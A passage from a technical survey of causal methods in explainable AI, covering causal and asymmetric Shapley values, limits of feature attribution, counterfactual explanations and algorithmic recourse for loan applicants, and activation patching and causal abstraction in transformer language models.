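Heskes and colleagues object that when a hidden common cause makes two features move together, asymmetric values can credit a feature that has no effect on the other or on the output. They also object that the scores can change when the analyst adds an arrow from one feature to another that it doesn't affect. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. Both inputs score 0.25 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, though neither influences the other, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 0.5, while causal Shapley values stay the same.

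Heskes and colleagues' own method also requires only a partial order. For features that the analyst cannot put in order, the analyst must judge whether they move together because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. Heskes and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with season placed before the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional values explained both predictions almost identically, by temperature. Causal values attributed part of each prediction to season, and so distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. This seems closer to how people would talk about the two days, though Heskes and colleagues leave it to user studies to confirm that practitioners find it useful.

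### What attributions cannot reveal

A positive score can be a very unreliable sign that raising the input would raise the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

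An attribution method that satisfies completeness can fail to show whether increasing an input would raise the score. Suppose a score depends only on savings, the average applicant scores 50, and an applicant with savings of 20 scores 70. Completeness then requires savings to get +20, whether the score is still rising at savings of 20 or peaked at 15 and is now falling. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether saving more would help. A causal graph does not help either, because the conditional, interventional and causal versions of the attribution are identical when there is only one input. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

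In the general theorem, the question is a test between two possibilities, such as whether the output is rising or falling near this case. Someone who ignores the model and guesses "rising" with a fixed probability p is right with probability p if the output is rising and 1 − p if it is falling, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on scores from a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total. The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to bend between the case and the baseline. These include neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models, for which the scores are informative.

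The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so the theorem does not show that SHAP is usually wrong about the models people build. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure, but such values do not establish this. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but the theorem concerns what we can infer from complete and linear methods, which do exist.

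*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a related result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that scoring inputs in groups can succeed where scoring them one by one fails.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, to learn whether more savings would help, one can enter a higher figure and look at the score. This fits the intervention claim well, because experimenting directly on the program answers the question that the attribution could not.

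Input scores also don't capture the steps inside a procedure. In one case, a bank refused Alice because she was a woman, without checking her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues report that SHAP splits the responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit.

### Three recent methods

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the causal graph from data instead of asking an expert for it. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. The algorithm removes a link if the pair tests as independent after accounting for other variables, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. A companion algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each effect by regression. Causal SHAP fills in missing inputs using this graph and multiplies each score by the input's share of the total causal effect on the outcome. It then rescales the scores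 so that they add up correctly.

One test used simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. Ng and colleagues used the SHAP scores from a model without coffee as the true scores for smoking and stress. Most of the figures they label as root-mean-square errors are sums of squared errors. The root-mean-square error recalculated from their scores is 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for the next best method, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

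Coffee gets a zero because the multiplication sets the score of any input with no causal path to the outcome to zero, however the model uses that input. A model trained on all three inputs may well use coffee as a clue to smoking. Causal SHAP would then correctly show that coffee doesn't cause lung cancer, but it would hide the model's reliance on coffee, which is a serious fault in a tool for checking models.

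On real medical data, Causal SHAP's gains were tiny. Ng and colleagues added features to a classifier in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome, compared with 0.8589 for the best rival, and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.6263. Results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences are weak evidence that Causal SHAP is better.

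*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAG-SHAP, which scores the arrows of a graph that the analyst supplies. The method fixes the value that one arrow carries and leaves the feature's other arrows unchanged. It averages the effect over orderings in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores. If x2 causes x1 in the worked example, x2 gets the full 0.5, because x1 only passes on what it receives.

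Asymmetric Shapley values agree with DAG-SHAP in that case, but the two methods differ when a cause and its effect interact, for instance when the model multiplies them. Asymmetric values always score the cause before the effect is known, so the cause gets no share of what the pair adds jointly. DAG-SHAP also uses orderings in which the cause's direct arrow to the output comes last, so the cause can get a share.

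Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on simulated data with four features, two of which affect the other two. The average error was 6.84 for DAG-SHAP, 19.80 for interventional Shapley values, 58.75 for causal Shapley values and 78.92 for asymmetric Shapley values. DAG-SHAP's error was 0.12 on census data and 0.08 on data about young men's wages, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for the next best method in each case. They calculated the correct answers by splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing arrow each and adding up the copies' asymmetric causal scores. This calculation treats joint effects the way DAG-SHAP was designed to, so the large gaps show mainly that the other methods measure something else.

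*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of scale. Like integrated gradients, the method moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values. It also trains a simple model to predict each feature from its direct causes, and credits those causes with the part of the feature's change that they explain. On simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, its rankings of features with no causes of their own almost perfectly matched the true effects of changing them. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours instead of minutes.

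Michiels and colleagues then tested the method on gene activity, using it to find transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. In a simulation with a known control network, it scored 97.8 on a scale where random ranking gets 0 and perfect ranking 100. For real blood cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, no true graph was available, so they took one from OmniPath, a database of known biological relations. Their method ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon much higher than standard methods did, but the standard methods were better at finding genes whose activity had changed. In B cells, 98% of the top 50 genes from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, had changed, against 63% for the new method. Biologists would therefore use the new method to look for the origin of a response and DeepSHAP to look for its signs. Michiels and colleagues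 state that their method is not meant for debugging a model.

### When the graph is wrong

Michiels and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how errors in the graph affect the method. In the gene simulation, they corrupted a quarter, half or three quarters of the arrows among the genes that drive the process, then measured how well the method still found the transcription factors.

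| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more damage than removing half of them. False arrows did little harm, probably because the model that predicts features from their causes learns to give little weight to an arrow between unrelated features. They may do more harm in practice, because an analyst is most likely to add a false arrow between features that are correlated, for example through a hidden common cause, and the model would then use that correlation in its predictions. Errors among background genes that play no part in the process made almost no difference.

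The other two methods have no comparable test. Sun and colleagues treat the supplied graph as correct in their main experiments. Ng and colleagues ran two simulations, and the PC algorithm recovered the right graph in both. They leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the graph to future work. If the algorithm misses the only path from a feature to the outcome, Causal SHAP will give that feature a score of zero.

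A reversed arrow, such as the one between income and savings, may also not be detectable from records alone. In the worked example, reversing the arrow between x1 and x2 moves half of x1's causal Shapley value to x2. With DAG-SHAP or asymmetric values, all of x1's score moves to x2.

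## Counterfactual explanations and advice on changing a decision

Attribution scores are a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to change, and a counterfactual explanation answers that question more directly. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling a refused applicant, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have got them the loan. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without lenders having to explain how their models work.

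### Finding the closest input that changes the decision

The method keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that is close to the actual input x:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input and y′ is the output the person wants, so the first term penalises missing the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

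Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squared ones, favours explanations that change only a few features.

In the loan example, the refused applicant has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a score of 60, and needs a score of 80. The median absolute deviation is 10 for both income and savings. Changing one input at a time, the applicant needs either 20 more income, a distance of 2, or 10 more savings, a distance of 1. The method therefore returns savings of 20. With λ at 0.01, the search would stop at savings of 18.75 and a score of 77.5, because moving closer to the target would increase the distance more than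 it would reduce the penalty. With λ at 1, the score reaches 79.98.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether a counterfactual explanation makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with race limited to the two values in the data, they got explanations with previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a distance based on median deviations, the explanations kept the grade averages and changed the exam scores. These explanations also changed the race of both Black students in the sample to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves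 race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Researchers have since added further requirements. Plausibility means that x′ must resemble cases that occur in practice. Feasibility means that the person must be able to make the change, which rules out advice to become younger. Diversity means offering several different explanations. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended this because running the search from different starting points often produces more than one. For the refused applicant, a diverse list would include both the higher income and the higher savings.

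Requiring explanations to be plausible can make the advice worse. No applicant in the example who earns 40 has savings of exactly 20, so a strict plausibility rule would reject that explanation and return savings of 30, which requires twice the increase the applicant needs. The rule uses only combinations that occur in the data, and these do not show what would happen to this applicant's savings after a pay rise.

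### Whether the explanations find real causes

Karimi cites Baron (2023) among critics who say that counterfactual methods lack causal grounding, and that this leads to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations. Baron's argument supports only the charge of incompleteness. It starts from the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause, under which a model's input is a cause of its output if some change to that input, with the others fixed, would change the output. Any correct counterfactual explanation that alters one input identifies a cause in this sense. If it alters several inputs together, we can treat the group as a single cause and each input as part of it. A correct counterfactual explanation therefore always contains some causal information about the model.

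A counterfactual explanation may leave causes out, because the search returns only the closest change. In the loan example, the closest explanation mentions savings but not income, which also affects the score. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that chooses its distance measure so that a change of race counts as further away than any other change. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if it affected every decision, and an applicant who suspected discrimination would have no evidence for a complaint.

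Baron's remedy is to test the other inputs too, alone and in combination, and give people a searchable list of the causes. This would help, but a model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to test, even without counting the different values to try for each input. The list would also leave some cases unsettled. A bank refused Alice because she was a woman, for example, but the list would show her gender and her bad credit as parts of one cause, whereas Halpern's definition counts only her gender as the cause.

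The features cited in counterfactual explanations are causes of the model's output, and Wachter and colleagues claim no more than that. They compare their explanations to statements about what someone believes, which can be accurate even when the belief is false. If a lender approves Capricorns because it believes they repay their loans, it is true that a rejected applicant would have got the loan as a Capricorn, even though star signs have no effect on repayment.

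They also defend leaving causal models out. Explanations can help people spot errors in their data, and a mistyped income does not alter the savings entry, so it makes sense to vary the two separately. An accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies would also be difficult to build and to explain to the public. This is a good defence for explanations that people use to understand or contest a decision, but it is much weaker for advice on getting a different decision, because the applicant has to change their actual circumstances, not just the entries on a form.

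### Choosing an action

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the closest input. Researchers call this kind of advice recourse, and the causal version solves the following problem:

minimise over A: cost(A; x)

subject to: h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

A is a set of interventions, such as do(income = 50), and h is the model's decision. F⁻¹ is the abduction step, and F_A covers the action and prediction steps. The interventions in A must also be feasible and their result plausible.

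With the causal graph, the refused applicant needs 10 more income instead of 20, because savings rise with income. The cost function counts only the extra income, since the extra savings follow from it. The other option, 10 more savings, is the same with or without the graph, because savings do not affect income. Whether earning 10 more is easier than saving 10 more depends on the applicant, and someone has to put that judgement into the cost function.

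Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation generally produces the feature values it describes only if the changed features affect no others. An applicant who raised their income to 60, as one of the explanations suggests, would end up with savings of 20 and a score of 100. The bank would approve the loan, but half the pay rise would have been enough. The advice can also fail. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and earning 20 more uses up all 10 of the applicant's savings, the score stays at 60 and the bank would still refuse the loan. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that treating features as independently changeable, which is common in this literature, can lead to wrong conclusions.

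Actions also differ in how they change a feature. Setting savings to a fixed value removes the effect of income on savings, but a gift from relatives adds to whatever the applicant already saves. With a pay rise of 5 and a gift of 5, the applicant would have an income of 45, savings of 12.5 + 5 = 17.5 and a score of 80. Some features, such as a credit score, can change only through other features, and others, such as race, cannot change at all.

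In a test on German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared advice taken from counterfactual explanations with causal advice for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. The counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. For example, the counterfactual advice for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Causal advice never requires more effort if the causal model is correct, so the test shows only how large the saving might be. The test also assumed that equations estimated by linear regression were the true ones.

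### Advice without the true equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, drop the assumption that the adviser knows the equations. They prove that, without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features. This holds for any amount of data, including data from randomised experiments.

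The loan example shows why. Suppose the personal term changes sign once income exceeds 40, so that people who save unusually little on low pay save unusually much on higher pay. At every income, half of people still save 10 more than average and half save 10 less, so no survey or experiment can distinguish this version from the original. An adviser who believed this version would tell the refused applicant to aim for an income of 45, expecting savings of 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 and a score of 110. If the original equation is true, the applicant will save only 12.5, and the bank will refuse the loan with a score of 70.

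The theorem does not apply to actions that affect no other feature. In this case, the simpler advice to save 10 more is also safer, because it would work whichever savings equation is true.

Karimi and colleagues offer two methods that aim for a high chance of success instead of a guarantee. One assumes that unobserved terms are additive and follow a bell curve. It uses Gaussian processes, which produce a range of curves that fit the data instead of a single best one, and averages the output for the person over that range. This average must exceed the approval threshold by a safety margin of γ standard deviations of the output, where γ is a chosen number.

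Their other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share all the features that the action leaves unchanged. In the loan example, changing income also changes savings, so no features remain to match people on, and the method averages over everyone. The average score is then twice the income, with a standard deviation of 20. If γ is 2, the average score has to reach 80 + 40 = 120, so the method recommends an income of 60, although this applicant needs only 50.

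Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. The table gives their results for a simple linear classifier, with the size of changes shown as a percentage of each feature's range.

| Source of the predicted effects | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Linear regression | 19% | 15.4 |
| Kernel regression, which fits curves | 41% | 15.6 |
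| Gaussian processes with a safety margin | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

Recommending modestly larger changes made the advice far more reliable. The choice of method mattered less for other classifiers. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, advice based on linear regression worked 94% of the time. But every method used the correct causal graph, which a real lender might not have.

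### When several graphs fit the data

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, study advice when the data don't determine the direction of some arrows in the causal graph. In their example of a mortgage applicant, either savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because neither feature can then change in response to the other.

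Their strict method fits Gaussian processes to every graph that the data allow and looks for the cheapest action that works on all of them. A relaxed version accepts an action that works on a chosen share of the graphs. Li and colleagues tested both on 1,000 simulated people in each setting, with these results for linear equations:

| Features | Graphs on which advice must work | People offered advice | Advice that really worked |
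|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80% | 92.5% | 95.4% |
| 10 | All | 54.8% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| 20 | All | 34.1% | 76.8% |
| 20 | 80% | 43.6% | 43.4% |

With 20 features, relaxing the rule meant that 436 people received advice instead of 341, but the advice helped only 184 people instead of 251. Twenty graphs fitted the data equally well, so the relaxed rule allowed an action to fail on four of them, and the true graph could be one of those four. All 436 recommendations passed a repeat check against the fitted models, so a lender that relied on this check would have missed that most of the advice did not help.

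Relaxing the rule can still be worthwhile when people have few options. In a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs, where applicants could not change their savings directly, the strict method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people. Requiring success on half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people got a loan as a result. Li and colleagues assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no hidden factor affects several features, so their success rates are probably higher than they would be in real lending.

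### Changing the score or improving what it measures

A lender uses the score to predict whether an applicant will repay. Borrowing money from relatives for a month raises an applicant's savings, and therefore the score, without making repayment more likely. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance (a change in the model's decision) from improvement (a change in the outcome the model predicts). In the paper's example, a hospital admits visitors whom a model classes as unlikely to have Covid. Taking cough drops may get a visitor admitted by hiding symptoms, but vaccination lowers the actual risk of infection.

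The causal recourse described so far aims only at acceptance. König and colleagues change the condition that an action must meet:

minimise over A: cost(A; x)

subject to: P(Y = 1 | x, do(A)) ≥ γ

Y is the real outcome, such as being free of infection or repaying the loan, and γ is now the required probability of improvement. Only actions that change causes of Y can raise the probability of improvement, so taking cough drops no longer qualifies.

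Improvement also brings a guarantee of acceptance if the model's average score for people who take the action equals their probability of improvement. Suppose the model accepts scores above a threshold t, and let η be the share of these people whom it accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so the average γ cannot exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

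With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, the model will accept at least 90% of them.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, assuming correct causal knowledge. In the three datasets where people could raise their score without improving, counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse led to almost no improvement. On data about programmers, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort. But people who followed its advice were also likely to get a favorable decision from other models trained on the same data, which was often not true of people who followed the easier advice.

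An applicant might still prefer the advice that is easier to follow, and König and colleagues accept that gaming a model can be justified when the model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also accept that advice on improvement is not enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. If a model predicts a high Covid risk because of a person's country of origin, advising that person to get vaccinated would hide the grounds for complaint, whereas an ordinary counterfactual explanation could reveal them.

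### When many people follow the advice

Advice that works for one person may stop working when many people follow it. Suppose an employer's model selects applicants with high GitHub activity for interviews, and 80 out of 100 such applicants are qualified. If 100 unqualified people then use software to generate daily commits, only 80 of the 200 active applicants, or 40%, are qualified. If the employer retrains the model and requires at least a 50% chance of being qualified, it will reject all 200, including the 80 who are qualified.

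*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and works out when advice remains valid after the model is retrained. The paper proves that it does if knowing which advice an applicant followed reveals nothing about whether they are qualified beyond what their updated features already show. The GitHub advice fails this condition because activity is an effect of programming skill, not a cause of it. Advice can also fail if the choice of what to recommend depends on such effects. In the paper's experiments, counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse often became invalid after retraining, while improvement-focused advice remained valid in a wide range of settings.

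*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies how a lender can choose a model that remains a good choice after applicants act on its advice. It gives conditions under which a lender can find such models efficiently, but the method requires a known structural causal model of how actions affect both the features and the outcome. For example, a lender would have to know how income and savings affect each other and repayment.

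## Experiments that change the inside of a network

Advice to loan applicants depends on a causal model of their lives, which lenders rarely have. A trained network is much easier to study because researchers can overwrite any number inside it and rerun the same input. The hard part is deciding which numbers to change and what to conclude from the result.

Most experiments in this section use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

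### The average effect of a neuron

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a network as a structural causal model with one variable for each neuron. They measure how an output y responds when someone sets a neuron xᵢ to a value α:

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

ACE stands for average causal effect. The first term is the average output when the neuron is set to α, whatever the other inputs are. The baseline is the average of that term over the neuron's range. In the loan example, setting everyone's savings entry to 20 gives an average score of 90. Savings range from 10 to 40, so the baseline is 50 + 2 × 25 = 100, and savings of 20 have an effect of −10.

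The definition could apply to any neuron, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply it only to inputs and combine the hidden layers into a single function. They also assume, as many XAI methods do, that no input causes another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) uses a causal graph of the inputs to split an input's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. For example, when an applicant's income rises from 40 to 50, the score rises by 10 directly and by another 10 because the higher income increases savings.

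One of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests used a small network that classified sequences of numbers with 98.94% accuracy. By design, only the first three numbers determined the correct label. Their method attributed zero effect to the third number, while integrated gradients gave it a positive score. To find out which was right, they replaced each number with random noise in a million sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The network had learned to classify the sequences without using the third number, so the zero accurately described the network, though not the rule that generated the labels.

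Averaging can also hide an effect completely. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, the average output is 0.5 whether an input is set to 0 or to 1. Each input therefore has an average effect of zero, although the two together determine the output.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies mediation analysis, a method from causal inference, to the hidden parts of a network. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease the drug was meant to treat. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a network, the mediator can be a neuron or an attention head.

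Vig and colleagues used this method to look for gender bias in versions of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", their example model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. Dividing the second by the first gives a bias measure y of 0.14, where 1 would mean no bias. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 2.4% and 31.5%, and y rises to 13.1. The effects of this change are:

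total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, mediator as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, mediator as for man) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, researchers run the model on the nurse sentence but give that neuron the value it has in the other sentence. No ordinary input would produce this combination, which isolates the part of the effect that passes through that neuron.

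To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, in which a nurse examines a farmer "because she", and compared continuations that fit the nurse with ones that fit the farmer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and changing 10 of them had as large an effect as changing all of them. The first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 may still matter, because many heads reduce the effect and cancel part of what the rest add. For the sentences about professions, the neurons with the largest effects were in the first hidden layer and in the word embeddings, the numbers that first represent each word. An untrained copy of GPT-2 small had a total effect of 0.12 on these sentences, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the bias came from training.

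### Activation patching

The calculation of an indirect effect is an example of activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of interest.
2. Run it on another input, the base, and overwrite the same activation with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the output with the ordinary output for the base.

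The choice of source determines what the experiment can reveal. If the two sentences differ in one word, the patch carries over only information that depends on that word. Researchers can also remove an activation instead of patching it. The simplest way is to set it to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual size. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zeros, so they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many other inputs.

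### A circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

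They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it feeds directly into a chosen part of the network. Effects that pass through other heads therefore don't count. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. Three of them, the "name movers", attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. In a separate test of copying, these heads put the right name among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head.

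Patching the inputs to the name movers revealed another group of heads, which stop the name movers from attending to "John". This group depends on heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

Some of the heads did not fit the simple procedure. A few lower the probability of the right name, which Wang and colleagues suggest may protect the model from being confidently wrong. Others, the "backup name movers", copy the name only when researchers disable the regular name movers. This is a problem for any method that removes parts to see whether they matter, because removing a head that is important in normal operation may change little.

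Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether it includes everything the model uses, and whether every part of it is needed. The circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. They left the MLPs intact. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains how attention heads move names but not the entire computation.

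The circuit has since become a standard example, but later studies give reasons to interpret it narrowly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of such prompts right. This is lower than 99.3%, probably because the correct name has to be the model's prediction, not just more likely than the other name. The published circuit explains the choice between the two names better than it explains these failures. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that circuits can fail on different kinds of input.

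The circuit is also now so well known that it is awkward to use as a test, because an AI agent that "discovers" it may be repeating its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit generated by OpenAI's GPT-5, which gets the main groups of heads right but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

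### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a network's factual knowledge should be changed where patching indicates it is stored.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token position, usually in several neighbouring layers at once, and measures the recovery:

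tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, restored activations) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that the restored activations carry the fact. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used such results to choose which layer to edit with its method, ROME. ROME edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and each of several layers, they compared the tracing effect with the success of an edit in that layer. If editing worked best where the fact was stored, the two would be positively correlated. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and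 adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% probably reflects the poor result at the last layer more than small differences among the others. ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer tested, so tracing had little variation to predict. These high scores still support the paper's conclusion, because edits succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

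They then made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and editing the weights to bring back the true answer. Tracing results did relate to success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. The difference between tracing and ordinary editing helps to explain the main result. Tracing shows that restoring an activation is enough to bring back an answer in a damaged run. An ordinary edit has to override the answer in an undamaged run, and a strong enough change in an early layer can do that even if later layers also carry the fact.

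The finding removes one practical reason for causal tracing, though it does not make the method wrong. Someone who wants to edit a fact learns more from trying edits at different layers than from tracing. Editing guided by localisation is still an active topic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), includes it among the safety applications.

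### Swapping the carry in an addition

Patching experiments can show that a part of a network matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simple algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-digit addition. The algorithm is the one children learn at school. It adds the ones digits and the tens digits, and carries a one if the ones digits add up to more than 9. The base is 27 + 64 = 91. The ones digits add up to 11, so the algorithm writes 1 and carries a one, and the tens digits give 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry.

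Suppose we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but take the carry from 18 + 11. The ones digit is still 1, and the tens digits give 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer is 81. If some part of a network holds the carry, patching that part from the source run into the base run should make the network output 81 too. This would be strong evidence that the part holds the carry, since 81 is not the correct answer to either problem. Patching in everything the network has computed about the source would give 29 instead.

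An experiment of this kind is called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use the term as another name for activation patching, but the algorithm adds a prediction for every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer:

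IIA = swaps with the predicted answer / all swaps tried

Here is how an imaginary network might do on four swaps:

| Base | Source | Carry in base → after swap | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 0 → 1 | 39 | 29 |
| 27 + 64 | 35 + 48 | 1 → 1 | 91 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 42 + 36 | 0 → 0 | 29 | 29 |

Three of the four answers match, so the IIA is 0.75. But a swap that did nothing would still give matching answers in the last two rows and score 0.5. An IIA therefore means little until we know what a useless intervention would score on the same pairs.

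*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. Even if the proposed algorithm gets a perfect score, a different algorithm could fit equally well.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

Early studies looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network why this can fail. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

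h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

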